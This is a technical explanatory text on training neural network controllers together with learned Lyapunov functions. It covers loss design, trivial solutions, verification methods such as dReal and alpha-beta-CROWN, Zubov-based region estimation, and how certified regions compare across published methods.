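For the pole whose state is a single number, V = x² was enough to define a penalty. For most nonlinear systems, nobody knows a suitable V in advance. Chang, Roohi and Gao therefore made V a neural network and trained it together with the controller in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020, first presented in 2019). Gradient descent adjusts the controller so that V falls along the closed loop's trajectories, and at the same time adjusts V to fit the controller.

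### One loss for V and the controller

Their loss, the Lyapunov risk, has a term for each condition that a Lyapunov function must meet. In continuous time, let V̇(x) be the rate at which V changes as the closed loop passes through x. Then

risk = average of [max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x))] + V(0)².

The first term penalises states where V is negative, the second penalises states where V rises, and the last keeps V at zero at the target. The average runs over random states from a chosen region. Any true Lyapunov function has a risk of zero. In discrete time, the decrease term becomes

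max(0, V(x_next) − V(x) + margin).

An expression of this form, like max(0, a − 0.5) in the previous section, is called a hinge.

The controller affects the hinge through the next state, x_next = f(x, π(x)). To work out how to change a weight of π, the training program multiplies three derivatives: the derivative of V at the next state, the derivative of the physics with respect to the control input, and the derivative of the network's output with respect to the weight. The second requires a differentiable model of the physics.

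The Lyapunov risk has no term that rewards good nominal performance. Chang and colleagues initialized the controller to the LQR solution, because gradient descent from random weights seldom finds a good controller, and then trained it to minimize the risk. Although the Lyapunov function V was a deep network, their controller was almost always linear in practice.

### Trivial and uninformative solutions

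If V is zero everywhere, the Lyapunov risk is zero whatever the controller does, and training can drift towards this solution. For the pole, let V = px² and x_next = ax, where a starts at 1.2 because there is no control yet. While a is above 1, the average hinge without a margin is p(a² − 1) times the average of x². Gradient descent reduces it both by lowering a, which makes the pole more stable, and by lowering p, which only flattens V. With small steps, the result depends on the starting value of p. If p starts above about 0.194, a reaches 1 before p reaches zero. If p starts at 0.1, p reaches zero while a is still about 1.17, so training stops at zero loss even though the pole still falls over.

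Reaching a = 1 isn't enough either, because the pole then stays wherever a push leaves it. The hinge therefore needs a margin. A constant margin can't be met close to the target, where V is already almost zero, but a margin of 0.75x² shrinks with the tilt. With p = 1, this margin requires a ≤ 0.5. However, training can also meet it by making V steeper. With p = 100, a can be as high as 0.996, and recovery then takes 796 steps instead of 5. A margin of 0.75V requires a ≤ 0.5 for every positive p, but V = 0 again satisfies it. Combining this margin with a floor such as V ≥ 0.1x² rules out both V = 0 and a steep V with slow recovery.

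Chang and colleagues pair the learner with a falsifier, a program that searches the region for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and adds them to the training data. The falsifier would reject V = 0, because it counts any state with V ≤ 0 as a violation. But adding those states to the data would not correct V, because their risk is also zero. An optional loss term that subtracts α times the average of V does discourage this solution, though Chang and colleagues introduced it to enlarge the region of attraction.

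On an inverted pendulum, the falsifier confirmed the learned V for all states at a distance between 0.2 and 6 from the target. The region of attraction from an LQR design was an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1, and a polynomial-based method gave 1.75 and 1.2. Across their examples, Chang and colleagues report regions 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. For two harder systems, a ducted fan and a multi-link robot, they had to relax the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the falsifier.

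### A reinforcement learning critic as the Lyapunov function

Reinforcement learning often has no model to differentiate through. Han, Zhang, Wang and Pan addressed this case with the Lyapunov-based actor-critic algorithm in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee* (2020). In actor-critic methods, the actor is the controller and the critic is a second network that predicts the total future cost of taking action u in state x. The algorithm uses this prediction, L(x, u), as its Lyapunov function.

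*Battery Model Calibration with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applies the algorithm to a tracking problem, describes how the critic learns. Its training target is the cost c of the current step plus the discount factor γ times the critic's value at the next state, where the paper takes the largest value over the possible next actions. Because the critic has to match recorded costs, which are positive away from the target, it cannot settle at L = 0. The actor then trains under the constraint that, on average over recorded steps,

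L(x_next, π(x_next)) − L(x, u) + α₃c ≤ 0,

where α₃ sets how fast L must fall. One learned multiplier weights this constraint. Another weights a requirement that the actions stay random enough for the learner to keep exploring.

The constraint corrects the weakness of discounted rewards described earlier, where a tilt that grew by 0.5% per step still had a finite total penalty at γ = 0.99. If the critic evaluates the controller's own next action, L for the growing tilt is about 13,300x² and rises by about 133x² per step. This violates the constraint, so the multiplier grows until the controller changes. For the halving loop, L is about 1.33x² and falls by almost x² per step, so the constraint holds for any α₃ up to 0.99.

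This protection has two gaps. The constraint applies only to an average, so it can again miss rare states. The critic is also an estimate, and an unusual push may move the system into states for which the critic had little training data. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) trains a third network, the disturber, which acts on the system during training so that the critic and the actor also learn from disturbed runs. *A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) keeps the critic but uses the multiplier to adjust two stability-constraint parameters that the engineer would otherwise have to choose.

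### One certificate for each subsystem

A single V becomes harder to learn as the number of state variables grows. Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, divide a large system, such as a column of trucks, into subsystems. Each truck i has its own controller and its own function Vᵢ, and both depend only on that truck's state. The difficulty is that neighbours disturb each other, so Vᵢ cannot fall at all times. Their condition requires a decrease only when a subsystem is badly off compared with its neighbours:

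if Vᵢ ≥ χ(Vⱼ) for every neighbour j, then V̇ᵢ ≤ −αVᵢ.

Here α is positive and χ is a function with χ(v) < v, for example χ(v) = 0.8v. At any moment, the subsystem with the largest V satisfies the "if" part, because its V is at least as large as every neighbour's. The largest V in the network therefore always falls, and every subsystem returns to its target.

An if-then condition has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a weighted sum of two hinges, one that grows with Vᵢ − max χ(Vⱼ) and one that grows with V̇ᵢ + αVᵢ. The sum is a rough substitute because the subsystem with the largest V has a positive first hinge even when it is recovering as required. The loss therefore generally cannot reach zero, and its value does not show whether the condition holds. Shrinking V also tends to lower the loss. If every Vᵢ is zero, only two small margins remain in the hinges. To avoid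 bad solutions, Zhang and colleagues rely mainly on the start of training, when they fit the controllers to a conventional one and then fit V to those controllers. A further term keeps the controllers near the conventional one throughout training.

In simulations of four small networks, the method had the highest reward on three. The table gives the average reward, where higher is better. The "Lyapunov critic" column shows results for a reinforcement learning algorithm by Chang and Gao that, like the actor-critic above, uses a learned Lyapunov function as its critic. The conventional controller is a droop controller for the two power systems and an LQR for the vehicles.

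| System (state variables) | One V per subsystem | One V for the whole system | Lyapunov critic | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five microgrids (10) | 2,027 | 1,887 | 2,235 | 1,935 | 1,431 |
| Grid voltage (8) | 2,484 | 1,078 | 1,086 | 1,086 | 2,252 |
| Five trucks (15) | 2,055 | 1,979 | 707 | 1,881 | 1,895 |
| Four drones (24) | 1,714 | 872 | 41 | 1,549 | 1,209 |

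The Lyapunov critic did best on the microgrids and by far the worst on the trucks and drones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of finding a correct V for a larger system, since a wrong V misguides the learner. If so, a bad certificate is worse than none, because multi-agent reinforcement learning used none and did much better on both tasks. They attribute the critic's lead on the microgrids to the fact that reinforcement learning rewards reaching the target quickly, whereas their own loss requires only that the system get there.

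Because each controller reads only its own subsystem's state, the same networks can run in a larger system of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues trained on five trucks and four drones, then tested on 100 of each without retraining. The lead truck's acceleration varied like a sine wave, which persistently disturbed the trucks behind it. Tracking errors were up to 75% lower than with reinforcement learning. They also prove that certificates carry over from the small system to the large one if the small system's certificates are valid and each subsystem in the large system has a counterpart in the small one with the same dynamics and neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the small system's certificates on finite samples without verifying them, so each Vᵢ is only a candidate.

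### Imitating a predictive controller

A Lyapunov penalty can also be added to imitation learning, where it may correct the imitator when copying the expert would not lead back to the target. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (Xie, Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) tests this on a simulated chemical reactor. The expert is a model predictive controller, which predicts the reactor's behaviour several steps ahead, finds the best sequence of inputs, applies the first one and repeats the calculation. It works with an extended Kalman filter, a nonlinear version of the filter in Doyle's example. Together they perform well but take 193 milliseconds per decision.

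The reactor has two state variables, its temperature and the concentration of a reactant. The sensor measures only the concentration, with noise, and every half hour the controller sets the temperature of the cooling jacket. The imitator is a recurrent network, meaning that it has an internal memory z, which it updates at each step. It has to do the work of both the filter and the predictive controller, because it receives only the noisy concentration and the target. Xie and colleagues recorded 100 expert runs of 80 steps each and trained the network on a sum of four terms:

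- the squared difference between the network's commands and the expert's;
- a Lyapunov hinge;
- an equilibrium penalty, which grows if the network would change its memory, or choose the wrong jacket temperature, while the reactor sits exactly at the target;
- a small penalty on the size of the parameters.

V is a quadratic function of how far the reactor's state and the memory are from their target values. It must include the memory because the memory is part of the closed loop's state, and if it drifts, it could push the reactor off target. The recordings do not contain the true temperature, so the hinge uses the filter's estimates and a model of the reactor to calculate the next two states.

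A quadratic V is simple, and the previous section showed how a V that is too simple can reject a good controller. Xie and colleagues reduce this problem with a condition that spans two steps:

τV(k+2) + V(k+1) − (1+τ)V(k) ≤ −S(k).

S is another learned function, positive everywhere except at the target, and τ ≥ 0 is a learned number. With τ = 0, the condition is the usual requirement that V fall at every step. Training arrived at τ = 0.81. With that value, V can rise from 1 to 1.2 on one step and still satisfy the condition if it falls to about 0.75 or less on the next (slightly lower once S is included).

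The proof that this still forces a return uses a second function, W(k) = (1+τ)V(k) + τV(k+1). The difference W(k+1) − W(k) is exactly the left side of the condition, so W falls by at least S at every step, and without noise it is an ordinary Lyapunov function. The relaxation would not help in the previous section's example of a stable loop with an unsuitable V. There, V rose from 1 to 4.25 and was still 4.06 one step later, so no τ would satisfy the condition.

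When there is noise, Xie and colleagues aim for input-to-state practical stability, which adds a constant to the bound for input-to-state stability. Some error may therefore remain even without noise. They exclude the trivial solution by bounding V and S from below by small, fixed multiples of the squared deviation. V can still grow relative to S, which would permit slow recovery, and only the penalty on parameter size discourages this.

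Training took 32 minutes. The trained network took 0.057 milliseconds per decision, about 3,400 times less than the expert. In a first test, it brought the reactor close to its target from all 100 new starting states.

This test could not show whether the Lyapunov penalty had helped, because the expert was already good. So Xie and colleagues weakened the expert by cutting its lookahead from ten steps to one. They then trained two networks on its commands, one with the full loss and one without the Lyapunov and equilibrium penalties. From 2,000 random starting states, all three controllers reached the target in 1,208 cases, only the network with the penalties reached it in 101, and all three failed in 691. The penalties therefore turned about one in eight of the expert's failures into successes.

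Because the second network lacked both penalties, the gain may come from either. The equilibrium penalty alone trains the network to output the jacket temperature that holds the reactor at its target, which may be what a short-sighted expert fails to demonstrate. Training two more networks, each with one of the penalties, would separate the effects. The comparison also counts only arrivals at the target, so it does not show whether the penalties made the network imitate the expert less accurately.

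### What 150,000 runs can establish

Xie and colleagues tested their condition in simulation and did not try to prove that it holds everywhere. They simulated 150,000 runs of the network trained on the strong expert, with random starting conditions and random sensor noise, and checked the two-step condition at each step. The check allowed the left side to exceed −S by up to the size of the noise at that moment. No run violated this relaxed condition or the limits on temperature and concentration.

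From 150,000 runs without a violation, they conclude with 99.9999% confidence that a new run has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the condition. If the chance were higher, the probability of seeing no violations in 150,000 runs would be below 0.9999 to the power 150,000, or about 3 in 10 million. The argument doesn't depend on the network's structure or the number of state variables.

The statistical result covers only runs drawn from the same distribution as the test, whereas a proof would cover every state in a region, including those that almost never occur. A dangerous combination of starting state and noise that comes up once in 100,000 runs has a 22% chance of never appearing in 150,000. If operators later start the reactor from different states, or a fault knocks it into a state that the simulated start-up never produced, the 1 in 10,000 figure no longer applies. The simulation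 also used the same reactor model as the training, so the result does not cover model error. The test did not include the networks trained on the weakened expert, so the evidence that the penalties help comes from different controllers than the evidence that the condition holds.

### Stability without a Lyapunov term

A loss can also lead to a stable closed loop without a Lyapunov function V. In *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) first train a small model of a large system, then use a standard method, LQR or H-infinity design, to calculate a controller for the small model. This controller may not stabilise the large system.

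Lutkus and colleagues simulate a flexible arm of 20 segments that stands upright. It has 40 state variables but only one unstable motion, a bend that grows by a factor of 1.129 per step. An encoder compresses the 40 variables into four numbers, called the latent state, and a model predicts how these four evolve. A decoder then reconstructs all 40 variables from the predicted latent state, and a loss they call the backward loss penalises the error over T steps. The alternative, a forward loss, uses no decoder and compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the true future state.

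If the encoder omits the unstable bend, the backward loss becomes large for long horizons. Over 40 steps the bend grows about 128-fold, while the slowest stable motion shrinks to 0.5% of its initial size. Training on the backward loss therefore strongly favours keeping the unstable motion and dropping stable ones. The forward loss has no such effect, because it doesn't include errors in predicting a motion that the encoder omits. An encoder that always outputs zero has a forward loss of zero, much as V = 0 has a Lyapunov risk of zero. Both losses therefore include a regulariser that keeps the latent state from collapsing.

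Lutkus and colleagues tested each of five regularisers with eight random initialisations on the linearised arm. With the backward loss, the H-infinity controller stabilised the arm in 39 of 40 cases at both T = 20 and T = 40, but in none at T = 10 or below. With the forward loss, four of the regularisers almost always failed, while the fifth succeeded in all eight cases for T between 2 and 20.

For linear systems, Lutkus and colleagues prove that a long enough backward horizon ensures that the H-infinity controller stabilises the real system, if the latent state has enough dimensions. They also prove that, under mild conditions on the system, the forward loss has optimal solutions whose latent state omits an unstable motion, however long the horizon is. No controller that reads such a latent state can stabilise the real system, even though the latent model is easy to stabilise. If a training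 program evaluated V on that latent model, the Lyapunov penalty could therefore fall to zero while the real system remained unstable.

Stability in this work still comes from the design method, which guarantees it for the model, while the loss trains the model to capture the motion that needs stabilising. The results therefore do not show that a neural controller trained only for reward or imitation would become stable. The training can also fail. When Lutkus and colleagues gave the arm three unstable bends, none of the 80 runs at any horizon captured all three from the usual random initialisation. All 80 did at every horizon when the latent model started with the growth rate measured in the data and kept it for the first 500 training steps.

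A nonlinear encoder and model worked better than linear ones on the nonlinear arm, where no proof applies. When the runs were so long that the arm fell over in about half of them, controllers from linear models could not stabilise it. Controllers from linearised versions of the nonlinear networks stabilised it from every tested starting position, including some almost 80° from upright.

### Zero loss on samples and the states between them

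The main objection to all of these penalties is that the condition can fail between the sampled states. Suppose a network applies u = −0.7x to the pole at every multiple of 0.01, where the training samples lie, but u = −0.2x in a narrow interval around 0.505. The hinge is zero at every sample, but at a tilt of 0.505 the closed loop gives x_next = x, so the pole stays at that tilt indefinitely.

One reply is that such a network would have to be extremely steep. Its output would have to change by 0.25 over less than 0.005, which means a Lipschitz constant above 50, whereas −0.7x has 0.7. If the engineer can bound the steepness, a decrease at sufficiently close samples does imply a decrease between them. For the halving loop with V = x², the change in V per step is −0.75x², whose slope is at most 1.5 in magnitude for tilts up to 1. At a tilt of 0.1, V falls by 0.0075, so if samples are less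 than 0.01 apart, V cannot rise anywhere between 0.1 and 1. About 180 samples cover both sides of the target. The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The same spacing for the four state variables of the cart and pole, each between −1 and 1, would require about 1.6 billion. Closer to the target, V falls by less, so the samples must be denser still, which is one reason proofs often leave out a small ball around it.

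*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) uses a similar argument to account for error in a learned model of the physics. The model is a network trained on samples, so it too may be wrong between them. To allow for this error, the paper compares each unsampled point with its nearest known sample and tightens the Lyapunov conditions accordingly. A solver then checks the tightened conditions over the whole region. If they hold for the learned model, the original conditions hold for the real system.

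Choosing samples better takes less computation than adding more of them everywhere. Random samples seldom hit a small region of violation, and samples from expert runs cover mainly the expert's usual paths, but a push can take the system elsewhere. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which covers systems whose physics depends on a varying parameter, searches for states and parameter values that violate the conditions, adds them to a buffer and trains on them again. It starts with the whole region of interest and later concentrates on the part where V lies below a threshold, which is the part that can become a region of attraction. This search improves V and the controller, but it may miss some violations, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

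Chang and colleagues agree that estimating the violation is not enough and that the conditions must hold at every state. They therefore use a complete solver as the falsifier, which always finds a violation if one exists outside the excluded ball. The penalty only has to produce a good candidate, and formal verification provides the guarantee.

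## Training for a certified region of attraction

Most later work on certified neural controllers follows the training loop of Chang and colleagues. A verifier checks whether the trained controller and the candidate Lyapunov function V satisfy the Lyapunov conditions. If it finds states that violate them, called counterexamples, it returns those states for further training. The loop ends when the verifier proves that the conditions hold.

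This is not guaranteed to happen. Retraining removes the violations found so far but may create others, and it may be impossible for the chosen networks to meet the conditions throughout the chosen region. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that without a good starting point, counterexamples accumulate until training fails. A complete check can also take hours, so many programs begin with a faster search, which starts from random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. They call the verifier only when this search finds no violations.

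### From a checked box to a certified region

A verifier usually checks a box, meaning a range for each state variable, but the box need not be a region of attraction. For the earlier closed loop x₁_next = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂_next = 0.5x₂, with V = x₁² + 8x₂², suppose the verifier has proved that V falls wherever both variables lie between −1 and 1. From the corner (1, 1), the next state is (2.5, 0.5), which is outside the box, so the proof no longer applies.

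The certified region is a sublevel set, the set of states where V ≤ c, with c small enough for the set to fit inside the box. The smallest value of V on the edge of this box is 1, so the set where V ≤ 1 is certified. It is an ellipse that covers 28% of the box.

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, find c in this way, by minimising V over the boundary of the box. This is enough in continuous time, where a trajectory must cross the boundary to leave the box, but in discrete time a single step can jump over the boundary to a state where V is also low. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, address this with a larger outer box that contains every state reachable from the inner box in one step. They set c just below the smallest value of V between the two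 boxes. A run that starts in the inner box with V below c cannot step into the region between the boxes, because V would have to rise, and it cannot step beyond the outer box.

Proofs often leave out a small ball around the target, and methods differ in how they treat it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do not check it, so strictly they prove only practical stability. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* covers the ball with a separate proof based on a linear approximation of the closed loop. Li and colleagues leave out a small sublevel set, V ≤ c₁, and prove that every run from the larger set V ≤ c₂ enters it and stays there. In their reported examples, the omitted set is less than 0.1% of the certified volume.

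### How a verifier covers every state

Suppose the closed loop is x_next = 0.5x + x³ and V = |x|. The verifier has to prove that V falls for every x between 0.1 and 0.6. (The negative side is a mirror image.)

A satisfiability solver searches this range for a state where V does not fall. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds. Solvers such as dReal can handle sines and the smooth units of neural networks because they work with intervals. Over the whole range, the next state is at most 0.3 + 0.216 = 0.516 and the current state is at least 0.1, so V rises by at most 0.416. This bound is too loose to show that V falls, because it pairs the largest next state with the smallest current one, which never occur together. The solver therefore halves the range and tries again. Between 0.475 and 0.5375, for example, the next state is at most 0.424, so V falls. With repeated halving,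 six pieces are enough to prove the condition from 0.1 to 0.6. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

Dai and colleagues instead chose networks for which a solver can find the worst violation exactly. Their controller, their V and their model of the physics all consist of leaky ReLU units, whose output is a straight line with one bend. The change in V from one step to the next is then piecewise linear in the state. For an ordinary ReLU unit, which outputs z = max(0, y) and whose input y lies between −L and U, the solver uses a variable β that can only be 0 or 1:

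z ≥ y, z ≥ 0, z ≤ Uβ, z ≤ y + L(1 − β).

With β = 1 these inequalities force z = y, and with β = 0 they force z = 0. Finding the state with the largest violation is then a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The solver searches a tree of choices for the βs and drops any branch that provably cannot beat the best solution so far. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

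In this method, a piecewise linear network usually can't serve as V on its own. Near the target it is usually a tilted plane, so after subtracting its value at the target, it would be negative on one side. Dai and colleagues therefore add |R(x − x*)|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R(x − x*), where x* is the target and R is a trained matrix. This term is positive everywhere except at the target.

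Dai and colleagues also compared two ways of using the counterexamples. One adds them to a training set. The other uses no training set and lowers the largest violation directly, by differentiating the solver's answer with respect to the networks' weights. For a pendulum, the training-set method took 8.4 seconds on average and the direct method took 224 seconds. For a six-state quadrotor, both took around 1,000 seconds. For a 12-state quadrotor, the direct method took 65.7 hours, while the training-set method had not finished after five days. They suspect that the networks overfitted to the few counterexamples, but they made only three runs on that system and call the comparison inconclusive.

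Bound propagation uses linear bounds instead of the exact search or the crude intervals. Between 0.1 and 0.6, x³ lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, 0.43x − 0.042. The next state is therefore at most 0.93x − 0.042, which is less than x. One linear bound is enough here, where the earlier proof needed six intervals, because the bound on the next state varies with the current state. For a network, the program encloses each nonlinear unit between two lines and combines them layer by layer into linear bounds on the output. If these bounds are too loose, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on each part, which is called branch-and-bound. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle many parts at once.

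The best-known program of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN. Yang, Dai and colleagues used it in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) to certify neural controllers, including some that must estimate part of the state from sensor readings. For those controllers, the verifier must cover every combination of true state and estimation error. Yang and colleagues also replaced the requirement that V fall throughout the box with the threshold condition described in the first section.

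Counterexample-guided training can produce networks that satisfy the condition but are hard to verify. Between 0.35 and 0.6, for instance, V falls at every state, so a hinge loss evaluated at samples is zero. Yet interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.516 − 0.35 = 0.166 on the change in V, which is positive and so doesn't prove that V falls. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) addresses this by penalising the verifier's bound on each piece of the box instead of the violation at sampled points, and by splitting the pieces whose bounds remain too high. Training therefore favours networks with tight bounds. Once the bound is negative on every piece, the condition holds throughout the box.

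In continuous time, the verifier has to bound the rate of change of V, which is the gradient of V multiplied by the system's dynamics. This product is difficult to bound with linear functions. Li and colleagues extended alpha-beta-CROWN with tighter bounds for the derivatives of common network units. They also removed a slow search for the largest provable sublevel set, in which earlier programs repeated the whole verification for each candidate threshold. Their program adjusts c₁ or c₂ whenever it finds a counterexample, then continues. The range between the thresholds only shrinks, so everything already proved remains valid.

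Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, tighten the bounds by restricting the networks. They build V and the controller from layers that cap the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. The cap alone limits how much a function can differ from its value at the centre of a small box, in proportion to the box's width. They also derive limits on the second and third derivatives of V, which make the uncertainty shrink with the square or cube of the width, so verification needs far fewer boxes. On a cart-pole, checking whether a two-layer V decreases took 13 seconds on a GPU, while dReal had not finished after four hours. The restriction makes the networks less flexible, which Wei and colleagues accept in exchange for faster verification.

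### Loss terms that enlarge the region

A small region can satisfy the hinge terms of the previous section as well as a large one, so training needs an added incentive to enlarge the region. Wei and colleagues evaluate V at points on the edge of the box. One term penalises values below a chosen level. Another penalises the standard deviation of V along the edge, because a sublevel set fills more of the box if V is nearly constant on the edge.

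In the two-variable example above, V ranges from 1 to 9 along the edge of the box, and its low values on two of the sides limit the region. Lowering the coefficient of x₂² below 8 would narrow this range, but V = x₁² + px₂² falls at every step only if p is above 7.1. The ellipse can therefore grow from 28% to at most 29% of the box. A larger region would require a V of a different shape or a change to the controller.

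Yang and colleagues pick states they want the region to contain and penalise V at any of these states where it exceeds the threshold. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, directly maximise the size of the region for a system with a fixed controller. They lay a grid over the state space and count a grid point only if V is falling there and at every other grid point where V is equal or lower. To make this count differentiable, they replace its yes-or-no tests with smooth functions.

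In the cubic loop, every state with |x| above 0.707 moves away from the target, so no V can be valid there. If the box extends to 1, an ordinary hinge still penalises all those states, and training may distort V trying to fix violations that cannot be fixed. By contrast, violations at high values of V do not affect the count, but a single violation close to the target removes every point with a higher V from it.

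The size of the box can also limit the certified region. After training, Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify successive square rings around the original box until one fails verification, without changing the networks. On a pendulum, this raised the average certified area from 132 to 821 for one type of V, so the original box, rather than the controller, had been the main limit.

The Lyapunov function V is half the squared length of G(x) − G(0), where G is a network that scales every distance by a factor between μ and ν. V is therefore positive away from the target for any weights, so only its decrease needs to be verified. The ratio of ν to μ limits how elongated the sublevel sets can be. In a test with a single random seed, lowering ν from 2 to 1 with μ at 0.5 increased the pendulum's expanded area from 558 to 1,511.

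A more flexible V did not always help. On the pendulum, a quadratic V reached 324 after expansion, compared with 821 for the network. On a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic V reached 55.8 and the network 24.2. Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest that the quadratic function generalised better outside the original box.

### Zubov's equation and the two-stage method

A Lyapunov function usually proves stability for only part of the region of attraction. In the middle of the twentieth century, Vladimir Zubov described a function W that gives the whole region. W is zero at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, and approaches 1 at its edge. Along each trajectory it also satisfies

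Ẇ = −Ψ(x)(1 − W),

where Ẇ is the rate of change of W and Ψ is positive away from the target. If a function meets all these conditions, the region of attraction is exactly the set where W < 1.

One way to build W is to add up a measure of the distance from the target over the whole future trajectory. The total is finite if the system returns quickly enough and infinite if it never returns. Li and colleagues use

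W(x) = tanh(a × the integral of |x(t)|ᵖ over all future time),

where a and p are positive constants. The function tanh turns an infinite total into 1.

Tedrake's example, in which x changes at the rate −x + x³, can be solved by hand. With p = 2, the integral from a starting state x is −½·ln(1 − x²), and setting a = 1 gives W = x²/(2 − x²). W is 0.14 at x = 0.5 and 0.68 at x = 0.9, and it reaches 1 at x = ±1, the edge of the region of attraction.

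For a controller still in training, nobody knows W, so a network has to learn it. The training of Li and colleagues has two stages. In the first, the program repeats these steps:

- It searches by gradient descent for one batch of states inside the current estimate of the region and another batch where V is close to 1. On the cart-pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so random samples would almost all have fallen outside.
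- It simulates a short stretch of trajectory from each state, often about 0.05 seconds, and computes a target for V from the distance accumulated on the way and V at the end. This avoids simulating every run until it converges.
- It fits V to these targets and to Zubov's equation, and adjusts the controller so that V falls as fast as possible.
- From time to time, it simulates longer runs from inside the estimated region and resizes the training box to contain all the states that the successful runs passed through, plus a margin.

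After this stage, nearly all runs from the estimated region converge, but V still violates the Lyapunov condition in places. The second stage uses counterexamples to remove these violations, while a penalty keeps the shape of V roughly unchanged.

In tests on the cart-pole and a six-state quadrotor, both stages were necessary. Without the first stage, or with random sampling in place of the guided search, no run passed any check. Without the second stage, every run passed a test with simulated trajectories, but a gradient search found counterexamples. All these variants resized the box, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement comes from resizing.

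### How large the certified systems are

Li and colleagues compared their method with three earlier methods for discrete-time systems, by Yang and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023). The table shows average volumes over five runs and, for each system, the better of the Yang and Shi results. The "Widening" column gives the factor by which a region would have to grow in every direction to produce the same gain in volume.

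| System | State variables | Best earlier volume | Two-stage volume | Gain | Widening | Check of the two-stage result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 (Shi) | 57.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | Proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 (Shi) | 303 | 2.3 | 1.5 | Proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 (Shi) | 2,947 | 6.0 | 2.5 | Proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 (Shi) | 1,169 | 3.8 | 2.0 | Proof |
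| Path tracking, wide steering | 2 | 24.1 (Yang) | 122 | 5.1 | 2.3 | Proof |
| Path tracking, narrow steering | 2 | 14.9 (Yang) | 73.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 | Proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 (Shi) | 306 | 330 | 4.3 | Proof |
| Vertical take-off aircraft in a plane | 6 | 49.9 (Shi) | 19,100 | 380 | 2.7 | Counterexample search |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 44.5 (Shi) | 6.64 million | 150,000 | 7.3 | Counterexample search |

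Li and colleagues summarise the gain in volume as 5 to 150,000 times, although their own figures start at 2.3. The largest gain, for the six-state quadrotor, is not certified. Their search found no counterexamples, but they could not prove that V decreases over the whole region. They proved only that runs starting in a smaller set, where V ≤ 0.2, never leave it. Comparing volumes also exaggerates the difference between methods, because small gains in width multiply in six dimensions. The 150,000-fold gain corresponds to a region 7.3 times as wide in every direction, which is still a large improvement.

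On the two-state systems, alpha-beta-CROWN finished in about four seconds, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. Li and colleagues reported a speed-up of 40 to 10,000 times. On the cart-pole, dReal returned no result and alpha-beta-CROWN took about 21 hours.

The method also produced a controller for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. More than a million simulated runs starting in the estimated region all converged, but longer searches still often found states where V rises. The controller may work throughout the region, but because of those states, this V cannot be used to prove it.

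Dai and colleagues certified a 12-state quadrotor, but their proof covers a neural network that approximates the quadrotor's dynamics. A more accurate network would have been too large for their solver. When they simulated the original equations instead, V sometimes increased along the way, although the quadrotor always reached its target. Wei and colleagues appear to have certified the largest system described by its actual equations, an industrial robot arm with eight state variables. Checking that V decreases took 9.5 hours on a GPU, and dReal had not finished checking the same condition after 12 hours.

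### A large region can tolerate little disturbance

None of the regions in the table accounts for a disturbance that continues. They do cover a single push that leaves the state inside the region. To see what changes under a sustained force, add one to the cubic loop:

x_next = 0.5x + x³ + w.

With w = 0, the region of attraction is |x| < 0.707, and V = |x| certifies all of it. Now suppose that w can take any value up to W in magnitude. A run that starts in the interval |x| ≤ c is certain to stay there only if 0.5c + c³ + W ≤ c, or

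W ≤ 0.5c − c³.

The right side reaches its maximum of 0.136 at c ≈ 0.41. At c = 0.7, which covers 99% of the region of attraction, it is 0.007. If w stays at 0.14, no interval is safe, and even a run that starts at the target leaves the original region after about 40 steps.

Ranking controllers by the size of their regions can therefore favour one that tolerates less disturbance. The closed loop x_next = 3x³ + w would have a smaller region without disturbance, |x| < 0.577, but it could keep the state in an interval for W up to 0.222, 63% more than the first loop tolerates.

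A certificate can account for the disturbance by requiring V to fall for every permitted w. For W = 0.1, the cubic loop meets this condition when |x| is between 0.22 and 0.57. Runs that start within 0.57 of the target therefore stay within that distance and end up within about 0.22. Wei and colleagues use the continuous-time version. They take the rate of change of V without disturbance, add the largest increase that a permitted disturbance could cause, and require the total to be negative everywhere outside a small ball around the target.

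Their pendulum had to withstand a varying torque and friction that together were at most 0.4 newton metres, about 4% of the 9.8 that gravity can exert. The certified region covered 72% to 75% of the state space considered, compared with 29% for the method of Chang and colleagues and 23% for an LQR. This result does not show how quickly the region would shrink under a stronger disturbance.

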